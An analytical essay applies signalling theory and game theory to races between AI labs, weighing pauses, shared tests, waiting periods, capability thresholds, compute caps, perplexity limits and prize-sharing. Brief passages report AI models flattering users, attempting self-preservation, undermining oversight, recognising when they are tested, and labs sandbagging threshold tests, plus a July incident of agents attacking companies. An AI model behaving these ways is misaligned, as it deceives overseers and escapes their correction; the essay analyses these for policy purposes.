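The first row can be checked with 100 hypothetical labs like B, of which 40 are careful and 60 are fast. The statement is made by 38 careful labs and 51 fast ones, so a lab that makes it has a 38 in 89 chance of being careful, or 0.43. Only 32 careful labs and 18 fast ones pause, so a lab that pauses has a 32 in 50 chance of being careful, or 0.64. Only the pause raises A's estimate that B is careful above A's threshold, making it best for A to be careful too.

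To raise A's probability that B is careful from 0.4 to 0.5, B has to do something that careful labs do at least 1.5 times as often as fast ones. The ratio is about 1.1 for the statement and 2.7 for the pause. Repeating the statement doesn't help much, because a fast lab that makes it once will usually repeat it. In this example, A learns more from a refusal to make the statement than from the statement itself, because almost every lab makes it and the few that refuse are mostly fast.

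The same pause would not be enough if A were more suspicious at first. It would raise a starting estimate of 0.2 only to 0.4, so B would have to send a second signal of similar strength.

### What makes an act informative

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a demanding act can reveal something about the person who does it. In his model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but able workers find it easier. Employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability as long as only able workers find it worth getting.

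The signal works because one kind of worker gives up more to send it than the other. A signal that requires the same large sacrifice from everyone can even mislead. With the payoffs used so far, a careful lab gains 2 if its signal persuades the rival to be careful, because its payoff rises from 1 to 3. A fast lab, which has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, gains 3, because its payoff rises from 1 to 4. If sending the signal lowers every lab's payoff by 2.5, only the fast lab has a reason to send it. A large gift to a safety charity has this weakness. A training delay can work better, because a careful lab has a use for the time. If the delay lowers the payoff by 1.5 for a lab that wanted those weeks for security work and by 3.5 for a lab that did not, only the careful lab will delay.

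Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a government to send a costly signal. It can *sink costs* by bearing them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, or it can *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise and may lose voters' support by abandoning it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with developing the idea of tied hands for American foreign policy in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

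A lab that delays a training run is sinking costs because it cannot get the lost weeks back, but it can still rush its next model. A lab that lets outside evaluators publish any broken promise is tying its hands. This does little harm to a lab that keeps its promises but a lot to one that breaks them, which is the difference Spence's argument requires.

Fearon's governments want to show that they are willing to fight, whereas labs that want to slow down have to show that they will not take advantage of others. Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his account, each side fears that the other wants to exploit it, and one of them can build trust with a limited act of restraint. The act must be large enough that a side planning to exploit the other would not do it, but small enough that a trustworthy side could withstand being wrong about the other.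 Kydd used this to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, including large unilateral troop cuts, helped to end the Cold War. For a lab, postponing a minor product is too small an act to reassure anyone, but a lab that stops all training for a year may not survive if its rivals carry on.

### What the rival believes in return

The worked update assumes that a careful lab will hold back, but a careful lab that distrusts its rival will still go fast. Suppose B's pause has raised A's probability that B is a careful lab to 0.64. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B trusts it, the probability that B will hold back is 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.45, which is below A's threshold. A should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 78% chance that B trusts it.

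A can improve B's opinion by answering the pause with a visible step of its own, but A may overestimate how well this will work. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own starting point. For example, A might put the probability that its precautions are adequate at 0.9, while B puts it at 0.4. If an evaluator approves 80% of adequate precautions and 30% of inadequate ones, A expects the evaluator's report to move B to 0.52 on average, just past the threshold, while B expects to stay at 0.4 on average. Both may welcome the evaluator, but the report is likely to disappoint one of them.

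Private messages can leave labs unsure of each other even when every message is true. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which can be adapted to two labs. Lab A knows that lab B is careful, while B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is careful. If A is careful, and only then, its computer automatically emails B to say so. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email is lost. Each email has a 1% chance of being lost, and both labs have a threshold of one half.

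If B receives nothing, A is almost certainly a fast lab, so B goes fast. If A is careful and has sent its email but received no confirmation, either its email or B's confirmation was lost. A's email is slightly more likely to be the one lost (50.3% to 49.7%), because B's computer sends a confirmation only if A's email arrives. A therefore thinks B will probably go fast, and goes fast too. If B has received one email but no reply to its confirmation, it reasons about A in the same way. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both labs go fast even after 20 emails have arrived.

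A joint public announcement avoids the problem, because it creates common knowledge and neither lab has to wait for a last confirmation. Both labs can then be careful in equilibrium, but they could also both go fast, since the announcement doesn't force either to act on it.

Rubinstein's result has several limits. If the threshold were one third, a 49.7% chance that B had received the email would be enough for A to be careful. The result also depends on there being no limit to the chain of confirmations. If both labs know that A will send one email and B will not reply, A can be 99% sure that B has read it, and both can be careful. Real people rarely reason through so many steps, and Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who saw 17 messages would still behave as if none had arrived. For labs, the most important limit is that the emails in the game are always true. A public statement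 removes doubt about who has heard it, but B may still doubt that A means it.

The best signals are therefore public and require a sacrifice. If a lab privately tells its rival about an expensive delay, it may convince the rival, but the lab won't know whether it has succeeded. A public statement reaches everyone, but it gives few people reason to change their minds if the lab sacrifices nothing by making it.

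### Why a lab might offer to slow down

A lab's offer to slow down can reveal something about the lab, but different motives can lead to the same offer. A lab that has fallen behind has less to lose if everyone stops. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic's proposals of November 2026, quotes a reaction suggesting that Amodei wanted the government to stop AI from improving itself just as Google might be achieving it. Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. Falling behind is a more likely motive if independent tests rank the lab behind its rivals when it makes the offer, and if the lab loses interest after catching up.

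A lab may also support a pause because it is short of computing power, even if it isn't behind. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September 2026. At the time, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand was straining its computers. A lab in that position gives up less by training more slowly. If this is its main reason for supporting a pause, its support should fade when new data centres open.

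A leading lab could want to slow everyone down to keep its lead. The terms it proposes are the best evidence of whether it does. A leader with this aim would favour an immediate freeze, or a limit set just above its own best model, and would want to keep using that model for its own research. A leader with other reasons for slowing down should be more willing to accept terms that restrict it before they restrict its rivals. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader protecting its position would want this, but so would any lab worried that being careful would put it at a commercial disadvantage.

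Alternatively, the lab may have seen something alarming. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. An alarmed lab should start to act before its rivals reply and be willing to show evaluators what it has seen. The alarm is more credible if rivals with access to the same evidence also slow down. OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation fairly well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety when it paused training after the attack. Anthropic's later delay fits less well. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused it. He had, however, urged every lab to behave as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

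A lab might also want rules that burden others more than itself. To check for this, rivals can compare what it supports in public with what it asks for in private. Tech Trenches compares Amodei's November proposals with a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. The draft would have let a court halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's essay called for an agency with much broader powers. The difference is a reason to doubt how much the public proposal revealed about Anthropic's real position. It is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, because the bill it promoted privately would have burdened them less.

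A lab can have more than one reason for offering an agreement, and a self-interested offer can still be worth accepting. A lab that wants to slow down because it is behind may keep an agreement until it catches up. Its rivals need to know when its reasons will change, and they can partly find out by proposing different terms and seeing which ones it refuses.

### Signals that labs can send

The table compares five signals that a lab can send without an agreement. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that a lab raises little concern under competition law if it pauses on its own, because it has made no agreement with its rivals.

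| Signal | What it costs the lab | Who can see it | How easily the lab can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying training | Weeks of progress, and perhaps later sales | Mainly insiders, unless evaluators know the original schedule | It can restart at any time, but cannot recover the lost weeks |
| Moving staff to safety work | Slower work on capabilities | Staff, job applicants and, in part, rivals who recruit them | Within days |
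| Disclosing incidents | Damage to its reputation, possible lawsuits and official inquiries | Everyone | Not at all |
| Giving outsiders access | Staff time and the risk of leaked secrets | The evaluators, and rivals if the evaluators publish | It can end the access, but people would probably notice |
| Supporting binding law | Little at first, then a lasting restriction if the law passes | Everyone can see public support, but few can see private lobbying | Easily before the law passes, with difficulty afterwards |

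Anthropic's delay shows how hard it can be to judge how much a lab gives up to send a signal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August. But according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which makes up for part of it. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original training schedule.

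Investors did not seem to regard the delay as expensive. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its value each day while it holds back a finished model and its next training run. The real delay left existing products on sale. If investors reward a lab for announcing a delay, a fast lab has a reason to announce one too, which weakens the signal.

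Moving staff is also easier to announce than to measure. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people would be about 2% of Anthropic's workforce in July. They could matter much more than that share suggests if they were among the people best able to improve the next model. A rival that competes for the same researchers may be able to judge whether they were.

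When a lab discloses an incident, it gives rivals evidence that it is honest about its mistakes, but also that its precautions failed. The disclosure is most informative if nobody else would have found out about the incident. Other disclosures are harder to check. OpenAI published figures on how its models had improved, but they come from the company's own code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

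Giving outsiders access can make a lab's other signals easier to believe, because an evaluator can confirm when a delay started or how many people changed jobs. The amount of access a lab gives is also a signal. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising evaluators the same access as employees, but says both have given less, partly to protect their trade secrets. Tech Trenches reports that after the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Careful labs also have secrets to protect, so a redaction does not show that a lab is hiding reckless behaviour, but it does leave rivals with less evidence for judging the lab.

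A lab risks little by supporting binding law while no bill is close to passing. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for shared measurements and incident reporting, which would restrict a lab less than the power to block models that Amodei wants. Rivals will learn more from how OpenAI and Anthropic lobby when legislators have a specific bill to vote on, because a lab that only wanted to look careful would then have a strong reason to weaken the bill.

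### Spirals of mistrust

Robert Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) how two countries that only want to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race. Each knows its own weapons are for defence and assumes the other knows this too, so when the other responds by arming, it looks like an aggressor.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic similarly had reasons to distrust the existing labs, and responded by creating new competitors. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 because they thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy developer of AGI than a for-profit company like Google, which then had the leading lab, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with a stronger emphasis on safety.

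Labs still use the supposed behaviour of others to justify their own speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says one reason not to stop is that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He also accepts that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over rivals but "also accelerates the field". thezvi objects that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices.

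Lab leaders' remarks about one another can add to the suspicion. Altman warned in August 2026 that a handful of companies might come to control AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* presents the comments as an apparent reference to Amodei. Even if Altman was speaking generally, a rival may take his remarks as an accusation and respond accordingly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complained more mildly in November that the company had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Amodei was critical in his comments on OpenAI's July incident, but he added that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure, because less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.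 A rival can accept such criticism without concluding that the critic means to exploit it.

A lab can also misread a rival by forgetting how its own behaviour looks from outside. Suppose lab A starts with a 0.4 probability that lab B is careful, then sees B going fast. If A assumes that careless labs always go fast and careful labs do so only 20% of the time, its estimate falls to 0.12. But if B distrusts A, B might go fast 90% of the time even if it is careful, in which case A's estimate should fall only to 0.38. A single costly pause by B would then be enough for A to trust it again, whereas at 0.12 A would need very strong evidence.

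Amodei thinks labs can move from suspecting a rival to imitating it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. A company has reason to listen to a good candidate who has chosen to work elsewhere. But thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other labs a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

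## Choosing what to agree on

Labs that are ready to make an agreement could choose anything from exchanging warnings about hackers to merging their companies. In general, the agreements that would slow a race the most also require each lab to give up the most.

### Exchanging warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to Felstead's membership list, Amazon and Meta have since joined, but neither xAI nor any Chinese developer has. Under the forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025, a member spends some staff time and has to admit weaknesses to its competitors. In return, it gets useful warnings, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Rivals don't see the reports that a member withholds. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

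Warnings can make accidents rarer without making labs more careful. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab that went fast alone had a one-in-five chance of an accident that would reduce its payoff by 10 units, which lowered its expected payoff from 4 to 2. If shared warnings halve that chance, its expected payoff rises to 3, the same as when both labs are careful. The belief threshold then rises from one half to 1, so the lab has no reason to hold back unless it is certain that its rival will. The forum could offset this by sending warnings only to members that report their own incidents, since a lab that hid its mistakes would then lose access to the warnings.

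In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to use the forum to counter *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies can share evidence about such accounts without revealing much about their own research.

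This cooperation has two opposite effects on the race. If outsiders cannot copy the leading models, they catch up less while the leaders hold back, so being careful is less risky. But the lead also lasts longer, which makes being first more valuable.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market, and neither company showed the other its unreleased models. The testers used an API, which lets outside software use a model. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the safeguards would not block the tests.

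OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more false statements.

Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. It judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

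Both companies published results in which a competitor's model beat their own. Such results are easier to believe than a lab's praise for its own product, because they do not help the lab sell anything. But each company chose its own tests and may have trained its models with similar tests in mind.

The two companies still had other disputes. Around the time of the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that forbid customers from using the model to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

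Testing a released model does little to slow a race, because the lab has already decided how much care to take. Testing the next model before its release could catch rushed work in time, but it would also show a competitor how capable the model was. The labs could reveal less by testing only for dangerous behaviour and reporting only whether the model passed.

### Common tests and a standards body

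If five labs all tested one another's models, they would need 20 arrangements, but only five if a single body did the testing. Hassabis proposed such a body in July 2026, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed work on the body but not its launch, which press reports at the time said could come in early 2027.

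A lab that joins an agreement on common tests can no longer choose its own tests or publish only the flattering results, so rivals can compare its results with theirs. This makes each lab more confident that the others are careful, but it changes the payoffs only if passing or failing has consequences. For example, a lab would gain much less by rushing out a model if large customers refused to buy models that had failed.

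Labs that write and pay for the tests have an interest in making them easy. They can also train a model on similar questions, so that it passes without being safer in use. thezvi points out that the main labs already test their models before release and let third parties test them, and sees the lack of consequences as the problem.

A standards body might publish only whether each lab had met the safety requirements, because detailed capability scores could make closely matched labs less careful, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

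### A waiting period for new models

None of these agreements limits how fast a lab may build. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Labs could try to do this with a waiting period, capability thresholds, a cap on computing power or a limit on a shared score.

A waiting period requires a lab to wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time it may use the model for safety and security research, but not for research that would make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes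 that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

A waiting period slows a lab by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, they do what would have taken a little over nine days with the new model, so they lose about five days. The table shows the loss for longer waits and for a model that speeds up research much more.

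| Waiting period | Days lost if the new model is 1.5 times as fast | Days lost if it is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 | 13 |
| 60 days | 20 | 54 |
| 90 days | 30 | 81 |

The first column may be closer to the situation in late 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That figure covers all the help the company gets from AI, so replacing one model with its successor probably adds less. The rule would slow a lab most if AI came to do nearly all the research, which is what Amodei wants to prevent.

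A lab that secretly broke the rule would gain the days it would otherwise have lost. With a 14-day wait, it would gain about five days, much less than the three weeks of progress that separated Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Cheating on a 90-day wait would gain it about 30 days, enough for the trailing lab to take the lead. A longer wait therefore needs stronger checks, especially because competitors cannot see how a lab uses its models internally.

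A lab could also weaken the rule without openly breaking it. Because the 14 days start when training ends, researchers could use a nearly finished version of the model beforehand, or fill the wait with final tests they would have done anyway. If the law covered only models much more capable than earlier ones, a lab could split one large improvement into several small ones. It could also describe work as security research when the results would improve the next model too.

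### Capability thresholds tied to safeguards

With capability thresholds, a lab may not build or release a model above a certain level of ability until it has suitable safeguards. OpenAI and Amodei both favour a version of this. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. For example, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers might have to develop a successor to *chain-of-thought* monitoring before going further. Developers now watch for bad behaviour partly with this method, which involves reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

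The two companies disagree about who should set the thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between labs, while Amodei relies on law. He would let a qualified agency set them, such as CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models. Neither company has proposed a value for the first threshold. OpenAI's essay also doesn't specify who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

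A capability threshold leads labs to compete on safeguards. A lab that reaches the threshold gains nothing from making its models more capable until its safeguards are ready, so it has a reason to move its best researchers to safety work. A waiting period doesn't create this incentive, because better safeguards don't shorten it.

Labs can cheat on both halves of the rule. A lab that wants to stay below a threshold could test its model without the tools and instructions that bring out its full ability, then add them after the test. It could also train the model to do badly on the tested tasks. Test results may also become less reliable because of the models themselves, since Pachocki expects future models to recognise more often when they are being tested. To cheat on safeguards, a lab could write a reassuring report that its staff do not follow. thezvi accuses Anthropic of having already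 written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

In one variant, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work, and other developers pause theirs once they hear of it. The lab that reports does not fall behind, so it has less reason to hide the failure. But its rivals have to stop because of a result they did not produce, so they will want to be sure that the danger is real.

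### A cap on computing power

A compute cap limits the number of calculations a lab may use to train a model. Researchers usually estimate this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations.

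Rivals can observe a lab's computing power more easily than most other things about it, because large data centres take years to build and use a great deal of electricity. But rivals cannot easily see what a data centre is doing. A lab could get around a cap on the computing power used in a training run by splitting the run into several smaller ones, renting computers under another company's name, or training a small model on the answers of a larger one.

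A lab that keeps to a compute cap can still improve its models, because researchers find ways to do more with the same computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, then after two years a lab under a fixed cap can build what would once have taken nine times as much computation. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gave this as a reason to prefer perplexity to computing power as a measure for pacing. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps.

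### Measuring progress by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set common limits. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, which are usual, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

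| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range in which OpenAI expects new transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI has used perplexity to measure its progress for years, while other tests have become too easy for its models and gone out of use. Pachocki also thinks a limit based on perplexity would work no matter how much of the research AI was doing. He wants labs to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they pass it.

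He acknowledges four weaknesses. Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not measure performance on any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training), including gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, so as models get close to it, small drops in perplexity may represent large gains in ability.

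The third weakness is serious for a pace limit. thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, because most of the progress came from later training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Labs can partly solve the problem of comparing their scores by reporting bits per byte of text, as Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested they might. Suppose two models both have a log-perplexity of 0.8, but the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average five. The second model predicts more text with each token, so it scores 0.23 bits per byte while the first scores 0.29, making the second about 20% better. Microsoft could compare its own model directly with OpenAI's because both models divide text the same way and OpenAI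 let Microsoft use its test text.

Under a perplexity limit, a lab would gain by scoring badly, whereas labs normally try to cheat on tests by scoring too well. OpenAI's test text is its own computer code, so a rival could leave some code out of pretraining, get a worse score and teach the model to program later. Using several different test texts would make this harder, though a lab could still shift more effort to later training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers' objection that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate.

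When OpenAI published its scores, it also showed its competitors more clearly where it stood. It accepted this disadvantage for the sake of common safety measures, but the scores may only intensify competition until labs agree on a limit.

### Sharing the prize

Labs could also agree to share the winner's earnings. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100 units. If both are careful or both go fast, each has an even chance of winning, but a lab that goes fast against a careful rival wins 75% of the time. Going fast also costs a lab 10 units on average in accidents. The table shows a lab's expected payoff in each case.

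| What the winner does | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 50 | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| Pays 40% to the loser | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Gives 40% to the public | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 |

If the winner keeps everything, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner gives the loser 40%, each lab does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Giving 40% to the public instead leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the labs lose their reason to go fast if the winner gives more than 30% to the loser or more than 60% to the public. Giving to the public only makes winning less valuable, while giving to the loser also makes losing less bad.

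Sharing the prize would also make the race in *Racing to the Precipice* safer. If the loser gets a third of the prize, it receives half as much as the winner, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams and µ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to 42% if they know everything.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, mainly so that AI benefits people widely. In one of the paper's examples, a company gives nothing from annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits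 of $2 trillion would give away $209 billion, or about 10%.

In the two-lab example, a 10% gift would lower the expected gain from going fast against a careful rival from 15 units to 12.5. The windfall clause would therefore do little to slow a race at that level of profit, though it would do more if a lab's leaders cared about the people who received the money. A lab can easily agree to the clause while such profits are far off. If it later earned them, it could try to avoid paying by moving profits to a related company or spending them on new data centres.

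Siegler notes that Microsoft and Amazon already have large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each benefits whichever of the two wins. But the employees who decide how quickly to train a model are more likely to own shares only in the company they work for.

### Joining forces

A merger would give two labs the same owners and remove their reason to race each other. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it asked Amodei to replace him and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and Amodei declined both offers, according to press reports at the time. Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, later testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first, that he had opposed the merger, and that the talks ended over practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

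In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging two of three equally matched teams lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%, if enmity and µ are both 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. The calculation assumes that the merged team is no stronger than the remaining team and that nobody leaves. But unhappy employees could start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

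If OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it, the effect would be similar to a merger but without a change of owners. The lab that stopped competing would give up its chance to win, so it would probably want a share of the profits or a say in how the other lab used its lead. A merger would attract more attention from competition authorities than any of the smaller agreements.

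### Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

A lab learns little about a rival when the rival signs an easy agreement. In the earlier example, lab A put the probability that lab B was careful at 0.4 and needed it to reach 0.5. If 95% of careful labs and 90% of fast ones would sign an agreement to exchange warnings, B's signature raises A's estimate only to 0.41. A can learn more from what B does afterwards. If 70% of careful labs and 35% of fast ones would report an embarrassing accident that nobody else knew about, a report from B raises the estimate to 0.58.

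The labs' history of cooperation gives some support to the idea that easy agreements lead to harder ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the information-sharing agreement in 2025 and were discussing a joint standards body the following year. Meta signed it too, but Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The other three may have moved closer because the same events alarmed them, not because sharing information had built trust between them.

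An easy agreement can also do harm if legislators take it as proof that the labs have the problem under control. Amodei's proposals for a law go much further than any existing agreement between labs, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts think even these would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. It also reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

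Some easy agreements would prepare labs for a pacing agreement better than others. A pacing agreement needs a way to compare models, so tests or scores that several labs accept would help even if they did not slow anyone down at first. A shared list of jailbreaks would help much less. Microsoft's decision to publish a score on OpenAI's test text is a small step toward a shared measure. thezvi has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, and notes that Anthropic may have had to wait until 14 December because of the restrictions that follow a share sale.

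The table compares the main choices.

| Agreement | What a lab gives up | What rivals can observe | Effect on the gain from going fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging warnings | Staff time and some embarrassment | Only what members report | Small, and can raise it by making haste safer |
| Testing each other's models | Control over bad news about its products | How released models behave | Small |
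| Common test standards | The choice of its own tests | Comparable results | Lowers it if customers or regulators require a pass |
| Waiting period | The new model's help for some weeks | Very little without inside access | Lowers it most when AI does most of the research |
| Capability thresholds | Progress until safeguards are ready | Test results, if labs share them | Removes it above the threshold and rewards safety work |
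| Compute cap | Larger training runs | Data centres and power use | Lowers it until more efficient methods make up the difference |
| Perplexity limit | Better pretraining and some secrecy | Published scores | Lowers it for pretraining but not for later training |
| Sharing the prize | Part of any large profits | Payments and published accounts | Lowers it, and more if the loser gets the money |
| Merger | Independence | Everything, for the two partners | Removes it between the partners only |

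## Writing promises that depend on what rivals do

Each of these agreements needs wording for the case where a rival refuses to sign or breaks its word. If a lab promises to be careful whatever its rivals do, it gives them a reason to move faster and take its customers. A lab can keep a vaguer promise, such as only to take safety seriously, without slowing down at all. A conditional commitment can avoid both problems, because it obliges the lab to be careful only if its rivals have the same obligation to it.

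### Making one promise depend on another

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual care is worth 3 to each lab, but going fast alone is worth 4. Suppose each lab can publicly bind itself before the race starts. It can promise to be careful whatever the rival does, promise to *match*, or make no promise and go fast. Matching means being careful if the rival has bound itself to be careful, and going fast otherwise. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

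| | B always careful | B matches | B makes no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A matches | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A makes no promise | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both labs promise to match each other, each gets 3. A lab that withdrew its promise would get only 1, because its rival would then go fast too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both labs to be careful, even though the game without these promises is a prisoner's dilemma.

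Two labs that make no promise are also in equilibrium, since a lab that expects its rival to go fast gets 1 whether it matches or not. But if both labs are choosing between matching and making no promise, the belief threshold has fallen to zero, because A does better by matching as long as there is any chance that B will match.

The matching promise is circular, because A is bound to be careful only if B is, and B only if A is. Moshe Tennenholtz solved this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program. One such program is careful if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise goes fast. If both players submit it, both will be careful, and neither has to predict what the other will do. However, if the two programs differ by even one word, both will go fast. Labs therefore have a reason to sign one shared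 document instead of each publishing a similar policy.

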